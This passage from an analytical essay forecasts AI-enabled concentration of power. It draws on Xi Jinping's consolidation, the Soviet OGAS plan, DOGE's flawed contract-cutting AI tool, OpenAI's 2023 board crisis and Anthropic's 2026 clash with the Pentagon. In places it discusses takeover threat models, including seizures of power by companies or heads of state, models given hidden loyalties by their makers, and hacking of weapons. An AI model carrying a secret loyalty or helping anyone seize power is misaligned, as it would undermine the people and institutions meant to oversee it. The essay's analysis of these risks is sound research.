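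*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) supports the broader idea that flawed systems can increase state power. It compares six AI systems used by police or governments, from American number-plate readers to a policing platform in Xinjiang, and finds that fragmented systems can help authoritarian control because nobody is clearly accountable for them. The study relies on public documents and does not measure whether any system reduced unrest, so it does not test the effect of facial recognition in China.

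### Fragmented databases and false reports

China's social credit system, which Sania and colleagues mention as an example of AI surveillance that scores people's behaviour, has never given every citizen a single score. The government published a national plan in 2014, but the system is mostly a collection of separate blacklists and records, many of them about businesses. The best-known blacklist stops people who ignore court judgments from buying plane and high-speed train tickets. Some cities tried points schemes for residents, each with its own rules.

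China's COVID-19 health codes had similar problems. These phone apps used colours to show whether people could travel or enter buildings. Provinces and cities ran their own versions and did not always recognise one another's, so a traveller could need several.

Yet the codes could be used for repression. In June 2022, officials in the city of Zhengzhou turned the codes of 1,317 bank customers red, many of whom wanted to travel there to demand their frozen savings. The misuse caused a national outcry, and the city punished five officials. The codes were a crude tool, and they delayed the protest without preventing it. In July a large crowd of depositors protested in Zhengzhou. Men in plain clothes beat some of them, and the authorities soon promised to start repaying the money.

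False reporting is an older kind of friction that better software does not remove. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning admitted that local officials had faked the province's public finances from 2011 to 2014. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the government built an online system for hospitals to report new infections directly to Beijing, but in January 2020 local officials in Wuhan kept early coronavirus cases out of it. The system depended on people who feared the consequences of reporting bad news. Generals may now hesitate for similar reasons to tell Xi that the army is not ready.

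### November 2022

On 24 November 2022 a fire killed ten people in an apartment block in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the residents or delayed the firefighters, which officials denied. Protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing, other cities and many universities. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper to mock censorship. In Shanghai some called for Xi and the party to step down.

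China's large cities were full of cameras, but surveillance did not prevent these protests. It was more useful afterwards, when police filled the streets and checked people's phones for banned apps. Some participants believed that officers had traced them through phone location data or facial recognition. The protests soon faded.

On 7 December the government dropped most of its zero-COVID policy. The protests were probably one reason, but the Omicron variant was also spreading despite the lockdowns, the economy was suffering, and the government had already begun to relax some rules on 11 November. We can't tell how much later the change would have come without the protests.

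Mass resistance may therefore have helped change a policy that affected nearly everyone, but it did not change who ruled. Xi had begun a third term as party leader a month before the fire, and is widely expected to secure a fourth in 2027, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

### Why the slow route met less friction

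Xi consolidated power over years, so he could postpone any step that looked dangerous. Elite disunity may have been considerable, but he could deal with it one person at a time, and the inspectors who detained his rivals were doing their normal jobs. Hundreds of officers never had to decide on the same night whether to obey him. South Korea's president, by contrast, needed soldiers, police and flight controllers to help him within a few hours, when everyone could see that something extraordinary was happening.

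Xi also needed less from technology than a plotter who relies on hacked drones to take the capital. The plotter may get only one chance, and a fault could end the attempt. A ruler in office can use a system that prevents a quarter of the trouble, leave the rest to police and censors, and improve the system later. Technical underperformance is therefore a reason to lower forecasts of a sudden seizure by machines more than forecasts of a consolidation helped by surveillance.

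Xi's success doesn't show that consolidation usually succeeds. China in 2012 had no legal opposition, independent courts or free national press, so he began with far fewer obstacles than an elected president would face. His case was also chosen because he succeeded. By contrast, Hua Guofeng inherited Mao Zedong's top posts in 1976 and lost them to Deng Xiaoping's faction within five years. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him as Soviet leader in 1964.

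Xi also hasn't shown that such concentrated power can outlast him. He is 73 and has no obvious successor. Lin and colleagues note that earlier leaders prepared a civilian successor by making him a vice-chairman of the military commission, but the commission's only member besides Xi is now Zhang Shengmin, a general. When Xi dies or leaves office, rival officials may have to bargain over power again.

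AI played a limited part in Xi's consolidation of power. He controlled his allies with appointments, party inspectors and detention, which Chinese leaders had used long before facial recognition. A forecast of AI-enabled concentration should therefore include only the amount by which AI raises the chance of consolidation. If a ruler had a 20% chance of consolidating power without AI and a 25% chance with it, AI would account for five percentage points, however often he used it.

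## Two attempts to run a state by computer: the Soviet OGAS network and the US DOGE

Chinese police bought facial recognition to help an organisation that already controlled the country, whereas reformers in the Soviet Union and the United States wanted computers to change how the government itself worked. In the 1960s the mathematician Viktor Glushkov, who ran a computing institute in Kyiv, urged Soviet leaders to manage the whole planned economy through a national computer network called OGAS. In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), with the businessman Elon Musk as its public face, to cut federal spending and modernise federal systems.

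The Soviet Union never built OGAS as planned, and DOGE fell far short of its savings targets. But the American civil service lost some of its power, while the Soviet ministries kept theirs.

### Glushkov's plan

Soviet planners set output targets for thousands of factories, and each target affected many others. More tractors required more steel, which required more coal and more railway wagons. Clerks did most of the calculations by hand. Glushkov warned that, without new methods, planning would eventually need the country's entire adult population.

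Anatoly Kitov, a military engineer, proposed in 1959 to link computers at large factories and government agencies, partly by letting civilian planners use the army's machines. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not support the idea, and Kitov lost his post and his party membership.

In Glushkov's version, a main computer centre in Moscow would connect to about 200 centres in other large cities, which would connect to as many as 20,000 factories and offices. Managers would enter their stocks and output on the spot, and planners could test a change on a model before ordering it. According to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, production would still follow the state plan, and Glushkov also considered electronic money. New East Digital Archive describes OGAS as more ambitious than Chile's Project Cybersyn, which tried to improve economic planning in the early 1970s with a network of telex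 machines.

Glushkov later recalled estimating the cost at 20 billion roubles over 15 years and telling the prime minister that the project would be harder than the space and nuclear programmes combined. The average annual cost would have been about half a percent of Soviet national income in 1970, a large sum for one project, but one the state could afford.

### The quarrel between ministries

On 1 October 1970, Glushkov presented his plan to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. The leaders had become more interested after learning about ARPANET, the American precursor to the internet. e-flux's *The Great Accelerator* calls the meeting "a disaster".

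The media historian Benjamin Peters explains why in his book *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016). The Soviet state was formally a strict hierarchy, but its ministries competed for money and control of information. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, did not want the network to go to a rival agency, the Central Statistical Administration, which would probably have run it. The two men who could have overruled him, the party leader and the prime minister, were away that day. Garbuzov proposed something more modest and gave the example of computers that controlled the lights and music in henhouses to increase egg production.

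The Politburo did not approve the full network. A party congress in spring 1971 had been due to authorise it but endorsed only an expansion of local information systems. The ministries then built their own systems, many of which could not exchange data. Glushkov kept campaigning for the full network until he died in 1982. Peters concludes that capitalists built the first computer networks by cooperating, while the socialists competed with one another.

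Much of the story about the meeting comes from memoirs that Glushkov dictated shortly before his death, and he had a strong motive to blame the ministers. Sources also differ on who the main opponents were. TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* names the ministries, the Central Statistical Administration and the State Planning Committee, and says the last two feared losing influence. The accounts are compatible if each agency opposed any network that another agency would control.

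Nobody ever ran the full OGAS network, so its failure doesn't show how well it would have worked. If Peters is right, elite disunity stopped it at the planning stage. Yee (2017), reviewing Peters's book under the same title, *How Not to Network a Nation*, quotes his view that the real story "has far less to do with the technology itself" than with institutions.

### Whether OGAS could have worked

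OGAS faced serious technical obstacles. In January 1970 the Soviet Union had about 5,500 working computers, compared with 62,500 in the United States. If each of Glushkov's 20,000 sites had needed its own machine, OGAS alone would have required nearly four times the national stock. Over two decades, factories made only about 350 of the BESM-6, the best Soviet computer of the time. The design was also rigid. Times Higher Education's *How Not to Network a Nation*, another review of Peters, contrasts its centrally directed tiers with the flexible networks being developed in the West, which could route messages around a fault.

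The Soviet army had already built large computer networks for air and missile defence, so long-distance networks were possible when the state gave them priority. Some of the Soviet computer industry's technical weakness had political causes. Ministries developed computers without coordinating, so the industry had few common standards for equipment such as printers and storage devices.

Doubts about central planning are a separate matter. Suppose planners track n products. Let x be the list of total outputs, d the quantities that consumers and the state finally want, and A a table of how much of each product goes into making one unit of every other. A consistent plan has to satisfy:

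x = Ax + d

A standard exact method for computing a plan for n products needs about ⅔n³ arithmetic steps. The Soviet BESM-6 computer could do roughly a million steps per second, so a plan for 1,000 products would take about 11 minutes and a plan for a million products about 21,000 years. The arithmetic was a temporary obstacle, because today's computers are vastly faster and approximations could cut the time enormously by exploiting the fact that most products are not used to make most others.

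Getting accurate numbers for A and d was a more lasting problem. Soviet managers understated what they could produce to get easier targets, and hoarded materials in case deliveries failed. The economist Friedrich Hayek had argued decades earlier that no central office could collect all the local knowledge an economy depends on. A network would have sent Moscow false figures sooner, unless it also made lying harder. Glushkov hoped it would, but that prospect gave factory managers their own reason to resist the network.

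The ministries' rivalry therefore explains why the leadership rejected OGAS in 1970, but OGAS might still have failed if the ministries had agreed. The most likely outcome would have been a smaller network, finished years late, that helped with some tasks and ran on unreliable data. In a passage reproduced in OODA Loop's *How the Soviets invented the internet and why it didn’t work*, Peters writes that supporting institutions often make all the difference. That seems right about OGAS, though it would have needed institutions that ensured honest reporting as well as ministers willing to cooperate.

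### DOGE and the dispute over its authority

DOGE started with the political backing that Glushkov never got. On his first day in office Trump signed an order that renamed an existing technology unit, the US Digital Service, and placed a temporary organisation inside it that would close on 4 July 2026. The order required agencies to give DOGE full and prompt access to all unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed. Each agency also had to set up a DOGE team, typically with a leader, an engineer, a lawyer and a human resources specialist.

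Musk's position was unclear. Trump said Musk ran DOGE, but the White House told courts he was an adviser with no authority to make decisions, and it named Amy Gleason as acting administrator.

Supporters saw DOGE as lawful control of the executive branch by the president voters had elected to lead it. In their view, officials who resist a president's instructions are exercising power without a mandate. Critics saw DOGE as a seizure of the executive, and some called it a coup. They argued that it was dismantling agencies Congress had created and withholding money Congress had voted to spend, under a man the Senate had never confirmed. DOGE is useful evidence whether or not it was a coup, because it needed the same things from officials, judges and software that a less lawful project would need.

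### Access to data, and the courts

Within weeks DOGE staff had gained access to systems at the Treasury, the federal personnel office and several other agencies. Lawsuits followed almost at once. On 8 February 2025 a judge in New York temporarily barred DOGE staff from the Treasury's payment systems. In March a judge in Maryland blocked DOGE from personal records at the Social Security Administration, which pays state pensions.

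Higher courts lifted several of the most important restrictions. On 6 June 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE use the Social Security records while the case continued. It also limited the information a watchdog group could demand from DOGE in a separate public-records lawsuit. In August an appeals court set aside an order that had protected data at the Treasury, the Education Department and the personnel office.

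Higher courts also lifted lower-court limits on cuts to staff and agencies. In March 2025 a judge found that Musk and DOGE had probably violated the Constitution in shutting down the US Agency for International Development (USAID). An appeals court suspended that ruling ten days later, and by July the State Department had taken over what was left of the agency. In May a judge in California halted mass layoffs at about 20 agencies, but in July the Supreme Court allowed planning for them to resume.

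These emergency rulings decided whether DOGE's actions could go ahead during years of litigation, mostly without settling whether they were legal. The interim decisions mattered more in practice because a court can later order an agency to reopen, but by then its employees may have found other jobs. Data are even harder to take back once copied. In August 2025 the chief data officer of the Social Security Administration, Charles Borges, alleged that DOGE staff had copied records on more than 300 million people to a cloud server without proper safeguards. The agency replied that the data were secure. In January 2026 the Justice Department told a court that DOGE staff at the agency had shared data through an outside service that the agency had not approved.

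Outsiders still know little about how DOGE handled its access. FedScoop reports that government auditors found few records showing that DOGE staff had filed financial disclosures or completed ethics and record-keeping training.

### The tool that looked for "munchable" contracts

DOGE's best-documented use of AI was at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former soldiers. In February 2025 Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA had at least 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government or health care, started work there on 17 March. By the next day he had written a tool to sort the contracts, partly with AI-generated code.

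ProPublica obtained the code and showed it to half a dozen experts, all of whom called it flawed. The tool gave a language model roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract and told it to label the contract "munchable", meaning suitable for cancellation, unless the work directly supported patient care. The instructions did not explain how the VA operates or which services the law requires. The model also guessed at prices available in public databases. It valued more than 1,000 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It labeled internet service munchable, along with a core part of the VA's purchasing system.

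The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica confirmed that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The true number may be much higher, because the VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts overall but would not give details. It is also unclear how many of the two dozen the VA would have cancelled without the tool.

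Lavingia admitted mistakes and said he would never advise anyone to simply do what his code recommended. He added that people had reviewed every cancellation and that VA staff had corrected the errors. The VA said its contract experts and senior staff had reviewed decisions several times, and it praised the exercise as a sensible precedent.

If those reviews were thorough, human friction protected the VA from bad software, but there is some reason to doubt that they were. Before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only hours to defend a contract that DOGE had targeted, and one email limited their response to 255 characters. Under such rules, even a poor list can affect which contracts are cut, because officials have to defend every contract on it and may not have time.

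The errors are weak evidence about AI in general. Lavingia used models that were already old and cheap in early 2025, gave them too little of each document, and wrote vague instructions. A better model would have misjudged fewer contracts, but it still could not have identified which services the VA considered essential unless somebody supplied that information.

### Targets, claims and audits

Musk's estimates of what DOGE could save fell quickly.

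| Date | Amount | What it referred to |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | At least $2 trillion | Cuts Musk thought possible, at a campaign rally |
| February 2025 | $1 trillion | Cuts Musk still considered possible, about 15% of the budget |
| April 2025 | $150 billion | Savings Musk said DOGE had achieved |
| July 2026 | $215 billion | Total savings on DOGE's website when it closed |

DOGE listed $110 billion of its final $215 billion in claimed savings on its Wall of Receipts web page, which covered contracts, grants and leases. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that the other $105 billion came from categories such as workforce reductions and regulatory savings. The group had pointed out errors and double counting when the page first appeared.

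The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, spent more than a year checking the page. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) reports that DOGE described all of its roughly 13,500 listed contracts as terminated. But the contracts that federal records showed as fully or partially terminated accounted for only 43% of the claimed contract savings. The auditors could not verify how DOGE had calculated 96% of the savings it claimed from grants.

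Part of the problem was the formula, which DOGE said took a contract's maximum possible value and subtracted the amount the government had already committed. That maximum includes optional work that an agency may never order, so lowering it doesn't necessarily reduce spending. The Air Force reduced the ceiling of one technology contract by $3.75 billion, and DOGE claimed $4 billion in savings, but officials can raise the ceiling again if they need the services. DOGE also claimed $1.7 billion for a contract supporting computer systems at military clinics, after agreeing with the Defense Department not to cancel the contract.

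GAO auditors examined 21 contracts for which DOGE claimed $7.5 billion in savings. They found that agencies had released $77.8 million in funds, about 1% of the claim. Roughly $50 million of this appears to come from a COVID-19 testing contract for which DOGE had claimed nothing, so DOGE's figures could also be too low. The sample was too small to represent the whole list, and some of the cuts to contract ceilings may yet prevent future spending, so GAO offers no total of its own. DOGE did not answer GAO's questions.

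Spending data don't show large savings either. Federal commitments on contracts and grants rose from about $1.97 trillion in the 2024 fiscal year to $2.03 trillion in 2025. DOGE may still have saved some money, since the 2025 fiscal year began almost four months before DOGE did and spending might have risen faster without it, but these figures rule out savings close to the original target.

Other estimates suggest that DOGE cost money. Democratic staff on a Senate committee attributed at least $21.7 billion of waste to it by July 2025. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that supports the civil service, put the cost of the workforce cuts at $135 billion that year, including lost productivity. Both had reasons to dislike DOGE, and lost productivity is hard to measure. The pay of employees who were not working is a firmer figure. A GAO report put it at $9.5 billion for 2025, according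 to ABC News' *Federal government paid employees $9.5 billion not to work in 2025* (2026). *Thanks to DOGE, Federal Employees Got Paid Billions to Not Work* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) puts paid leave under the main resignation scheme at $6.7 billion.

Forecasters would greatly overestimate friction if they divided $215 billion by DOGE's $2 trillion target and concluded that friction stops about nine-tenths of such a plan. The target exceeded the entire annual budget for everything Congress funds year by year, including defence. It was impossible to reach without deep cuts to pensions, health care or the military, which DOGE mostly left alone.

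### Fewer civil servants, but little software to replace them

The federal workforce shrank by about 216,000 people in 2025, according to ABC News. That is roughly 9% of some 2.4 million civilian employees. DOGE was not responsible for the whole decline, since Trump also froze hiring and agency heads made their own cuts. Most people who left were not fired, and many accepted an offer to resign but stay on full pay for several months.

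Even this large reduction could account for only a small part of the promised savings. If each departing employee had cost $150,000 a year in pay and benefits, the government would save about $32 billion a year, less than 2% of Musk's $2 trillion.

DOGE also wanted software to do more of the work that remained. In March 2025 its officials proposed consolidating the VA's benefits claims department by relying more on AI, according to documents that ProPublica obtained. DOGE also helped the personnel office move retirement applications online, after decades of storing the paper files in a former limestone mine. But this fell far short of automating the agency, and there is no public evidence that AI took over most of the work of the 216,000.

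The cuts may even have made automation harder. To replace an official with software, an agency needs someone who knows what the official does, including in cases the written rules don't cover. It also needs engineers to build the system and experienced staff to catch its mistakes. The administration closed 18F, a team of federal employees who helped other agencies build and buy technology, in March 2025, and some engineers at the renamed Digital Service resigned in protest. At the Energy Department, about 3,000 people took the resignation offer, at a cost of $235 million. Nearly a third of them held jobs the department considered critical to its mission, according to another GAO audit described in *Elon Musk’s DOGE cost the Energy Department $235 million to pay workers* (Rogelberg, 2026).

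USAID lost so many staff that nobody updated the federal records of several thousand cancelled contracts. When the auditors asked about them, the State Department said it had no access to USAID's old systems. The cuts had therefore made it harder for the government to find out how much they had saved.

### The break between Musk and Trump

Other senior officials resisted Musk well before he quarrelled with the president. In February 2025 he demanded that every federal employee send a list of the week's accomplishments and warned that failing to reply would count as resignation. Several agencies told their staff not to reply, including the FBI, whose director Trump had just appointed. Like the Soviet ministers, the agency heads were protecting their own authority. In March Trump told his cabinet that department heads, rather than Musk, would decide whom to dismiss.

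Musk left Washington on 30 May, and several of his closest aides left with him. Within days he and Trump were attacking each other in public over a large tax and spending bill that Musk thought would increase the deficit.

The quarrel removed DOGE's most powerful advocate but did not undo its work. Some DOGE staff had taken permanent jobs at agencies. Russell Vought, who heads the White House budget office, said DOGE's work was becoming a normal part of government. By November 2025, the head of the personnel office was saying DOGE no longer existed as a central body.

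DOGE's temporary organisation ended on schedule on 4 July 2026. According to WTOP News' *DOGE won’t get a closing report detailing savings or workforce cuts* (2026), the president's proposed budget contains no money for DOGE, and the budget office will not publish a final account of the savings or job losses.

### What friction stopped, and who gained power

Friction held back DOGE's savings and most of its automation, but it did much less to stop the job cuts or the access to data, probably because those required fewer people to cooperate. To get into a database, DOGE needed an order from an agency head and someone to create an account. A few officials could send a resignation offer to two million people. But lasting savings depend on Congress, which in July 2025 agreed to cancel only $9 billion of the spending it had approved, and on agencies not buying the same services again. Automation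 that works needs skilled people for years.

A project can therefore fail at its stated aim and still shift power. The presidency gained most clearly. Agencies have fewer experienced officials who might object to an instruction, and new appointees know how quickly their jobs could disappear. The White House also showed that it could close an agency in practice before the courts decided whether it was allowed to. Musk gained less, because his enormous influence over four months depended on Trump's support and mostly ended when he lost it.

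Some of this shift is reversible. A future president could hire more civil servants, and Congress could rebuild USAID, though neither could easily restore the lost experience. Supporters would argue that the presidency only recovered authority it should always have had. A forecaster does not need to settle that argument, because a change in who holds power matters to the forecast whether or not it was justified.

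OGAS failed without shifting much power, probably because Soviet leaders rejected it before it could take anything away from them. The ministries ended up with more computers of their own. DOGE, by contrast, removed people and opened databases before anyone knew whether its software worked.

Suppose a programme to automate a government has a 30% chance of working as promised. If it works, there is a 90% chance that it greatly strengthens the ruler. If it fails, there is still a 40% chance, because the ruler has already removed officials and collected their data. The total probability is:

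0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.27 + 0.28 = 0.55

A forecaster who treats every technical failure as a failure to gain power would stop at 27%. However, a forecast of AI-enabled power concentration should count only the part that AI adds, as with Xi's consolidation. At DOGE, presidential orders and resignation offers did far more than AI to change who was in charge.

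## Splits among the people who control AI, 2023 to 2026

When Musk fell out with President Trump, he lost most of his influence in Washington, but the presidency kept what it had gained through DOGE. Elite disunity can change who holds power without making it less concentrated. This matters for AI because a few executives, investors and officials control the strongest systems, and some of them are bitter rivals. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the military use of its Claude models, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the models.

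### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. Its board had a duty to the nonprofit's mission of developing advanced AI for everyone's benefit, not to the investors. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no board seat. On Friday 17 November, four directors dismissed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company. They said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Newsio, 2023) and gave almost no details.

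The board had the legal right to fire Sam Altman, but it could not stop others from leaving. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day. On Sunday the board replaced its first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, with Emmett Shear, who used to run the video site Twitch. On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft, according to DW's *Ousted OpenAI chief Sam Altman to join Microsoft*.

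OpenAI's employees then threatened in an open letter to follow Altman to Microsoft unless he returned and the board resigned. Newsio counted 505 signatures, and by Tuesday at least 725 of about 770 employees had signed, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). Murati signed. Sutskever also signed and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). Late on Tuesday OpenAI agreed to take Altman back under a new board, which kept only one of the four directors who had dismissed him.

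| | Formal power | Leverage in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Could dismiss and appoint chief executives | Little, once the staff threatened to go |
| Staff | None | Could leave almost all at once, with jobs waiting |
| Microsoft | No board seat | Supplied money and computers, and could hire the staff |
| Altman | None after his dismissal | Had the support of staff and major investors |

A walkout is a coordination game, and this one was unusually easy to win. Employees could watch the number of signatures rise, so they did not have to guess what their colleagues would do. They also had little to lose if it failed, because Microsoft had assured them of jobs. An employee whose possible loss is a tenth of the possible gain should sign if the chance of success is at least about 9%, by the formula used earlier for officers deciding whether to join a coup.

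Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would have lost much of the proceeds if the company had collapsed. The staff therefore used their power to defeat the board, the one body that could dismiss the chief executive, rather than to constrain him.

### What the participants said later

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes one reason the board distrusted Altman. In winter 2022 he told the directors that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

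Sutskever described the planning in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year and waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. He sent the outside directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of persistent lying and relied heavily on material from Murati. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. He also testified that, after the dismissal, the board discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI.

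This fits Capozza's picture of plotters who wait for good odds, except that Sutskever counted his support among the directors without accounting for the employees. The episode could also have left power more concentrated, because a merger would have combined two of the leading developers.

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an outside law firm's review. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their powers, that they had removed Altman because trust had broken down and not over product safety, and that his conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board. Sutskever and Murati both left OpenAI in 2024 and later founded their own AI companies, as Anthropic's founders had done. Unlike a general whom Xi dismisses, an AI researcher who loses a power struggle can raise money and become a competitor. These departures are probably the best evidence that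 quarrels among AI's elites sometimes disperse power.

### Why the staff had to be hard to replace

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) quoted a prediction that OpenAI without its leading people would be "a shell of what it once was". The board would still have owned the models, but few people knew how to run and improve them, and most of those had just signed the letter or worked for competitors.

AI that can do the same work would weaken this threat. Let a be the share of a company's work that AI can do without its staff, and w the share of staff who leave. The share of the work that still gets done is:

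a + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

The walkout at OpenAI would have included about 94% of the staff. Without automation, 6% of the work would have continued. That share would have been 53% if AI could have done half of the work, and 91% if it could have done nine-tenths. A company that needs half of its work done to survive could withstand such a walkout once AI can do about 47% of the work.

Tasks are not interchangeable, though the formula treats them as if they were. A few engineers who understand an essential system could keep their leverage long after AI had taken over most other jobs. The board would also need the AI to obey it, and the people who control the passwords might oppose the board.

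Microsoft's leverage would last longer, because automated researchers need more computing power than human ones. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. As AI takes over more research, power in a dispute like OpenAI's is therefore likely to move from employees to the owners of data centres.

### Two limits on the military use of Claude

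US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not foresee what AI could do in mass surveillance.

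Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits in its policy. A president willing to break the law could also have broken the contract.

On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He also raised the possibility of instead declaring Anthropic essential to national security and forcing it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the military six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth forbade every military contractor to do any business with the company.

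Most of the government complied at once. The federal personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and within a week the Treasury had removed it. A year earlier, several agencies had told their staff to ignore Musk's demand for weekly reports, but this order came from the president and was easy for most agencies to follow. Officials were less united in their aims. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here." In April, senior White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its restricted Mythos model.

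The measures threatened more than Anthropic's government contracts. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and it feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The department had praised Claude for two years under the same limits, and it kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat.

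Lin's first ruling left in force a broader designation under the second law, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it in April and upheld it 2–1 on 25 September. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

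Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

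The Pentagon stopped using Claude by early October, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). It had originally aimed to stop by the end of August, but Claude was built into many systems, as 정 (2026) explains in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. Anthropic's refusal therefore delayed the military's unrestricted access to a leading model by months at most, and by less wherever another company's model was ready.

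### Whose veto is dangerous

Both sides claimed to be preventing a concentration of power. Amodei had written that democracies need firm limits on AI to avoid "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, puts the government's case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

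This argument has some merit. The department's lawyers argued that Anthropic could secretly change Claude before delivery, a danger much like the secret loyalties Forethought describes. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had done so or planned to. The department and its cloud suppliers also test each new model before using it, though a test can miss a well-hidden loyalty.

The same argument could be used against an important safeguard, which is training military models to refuse unlawful orders. The lawyers worried that Anthropic would build its "moral and policy judgments" into a model, and such training could fit that description. The appeals court did not forbid such training, but companies have now seen what a supplier can lose when the government stops trusting it, and they may decide to leave the refusals out. That would make singular loyalty to a head of state more likely, even if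 nobody intended it.

### What the other companies did

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), by September the military had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Claude and was using ChatGPT and Grok, which is made by Musk's company xAI, for that work. Michael told reporters that soldiers preferred ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster, though he had an obvious reason to play down the loss of Claude.

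Some employees of rival companies sided with Anthropic. Staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief in Washington in a personal capacity, and 38 people from major AI companies supported Anthropic in California. These briefs did not stop any employer from taking over the work. In November 2023, by contrast, more than nine-tenths of one company's staff threatened to leave together.

A refusal protects the public only if every adequate supplier refuses. If each company has a 50% chance of refusing an improper demand, the chance that a government gets nothing is 50% with one possible supplier and about 6% (0.5⁴) with four that decide independently. Real companies do not decide independently. Each knows that a rival may take the contract, which makes refusal less attractive, though a shared public commitment or a staff revolt across the industry could make refusal more likely.

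Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, even apart from the dispute with Anthropic, because the leading company changes every month or even every week.

### How short gaps help some people and hurt others

Measurements of the gap between open-weight and closed models support Michael's point. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer gap in hacking, the skill a plotter would need to take over other people's weapons.

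Gaps this short make it hard for one company to seize power, but a company can add to its lead by holding a model back. If its public models are three months ahead and it keeps a stronger one to itself for four months, its real lead is about seven months. Each month of lead would also matter more if AI greatly accelerated research. Few people can run a million copies of a model, even one that anyone can download.

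A short gap between developers mostly helps a head of state, because it makes every supplier replaceable. Forecasters should therefore not apply the same discount for elite disunity to seizures by companies and by heads of state. Rivalry between developers is a good reason to lower the forecast for a company, but a much weaker one for a president, who can buy from whichever company agrees to sell.

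### Signs that the rivals are aligning

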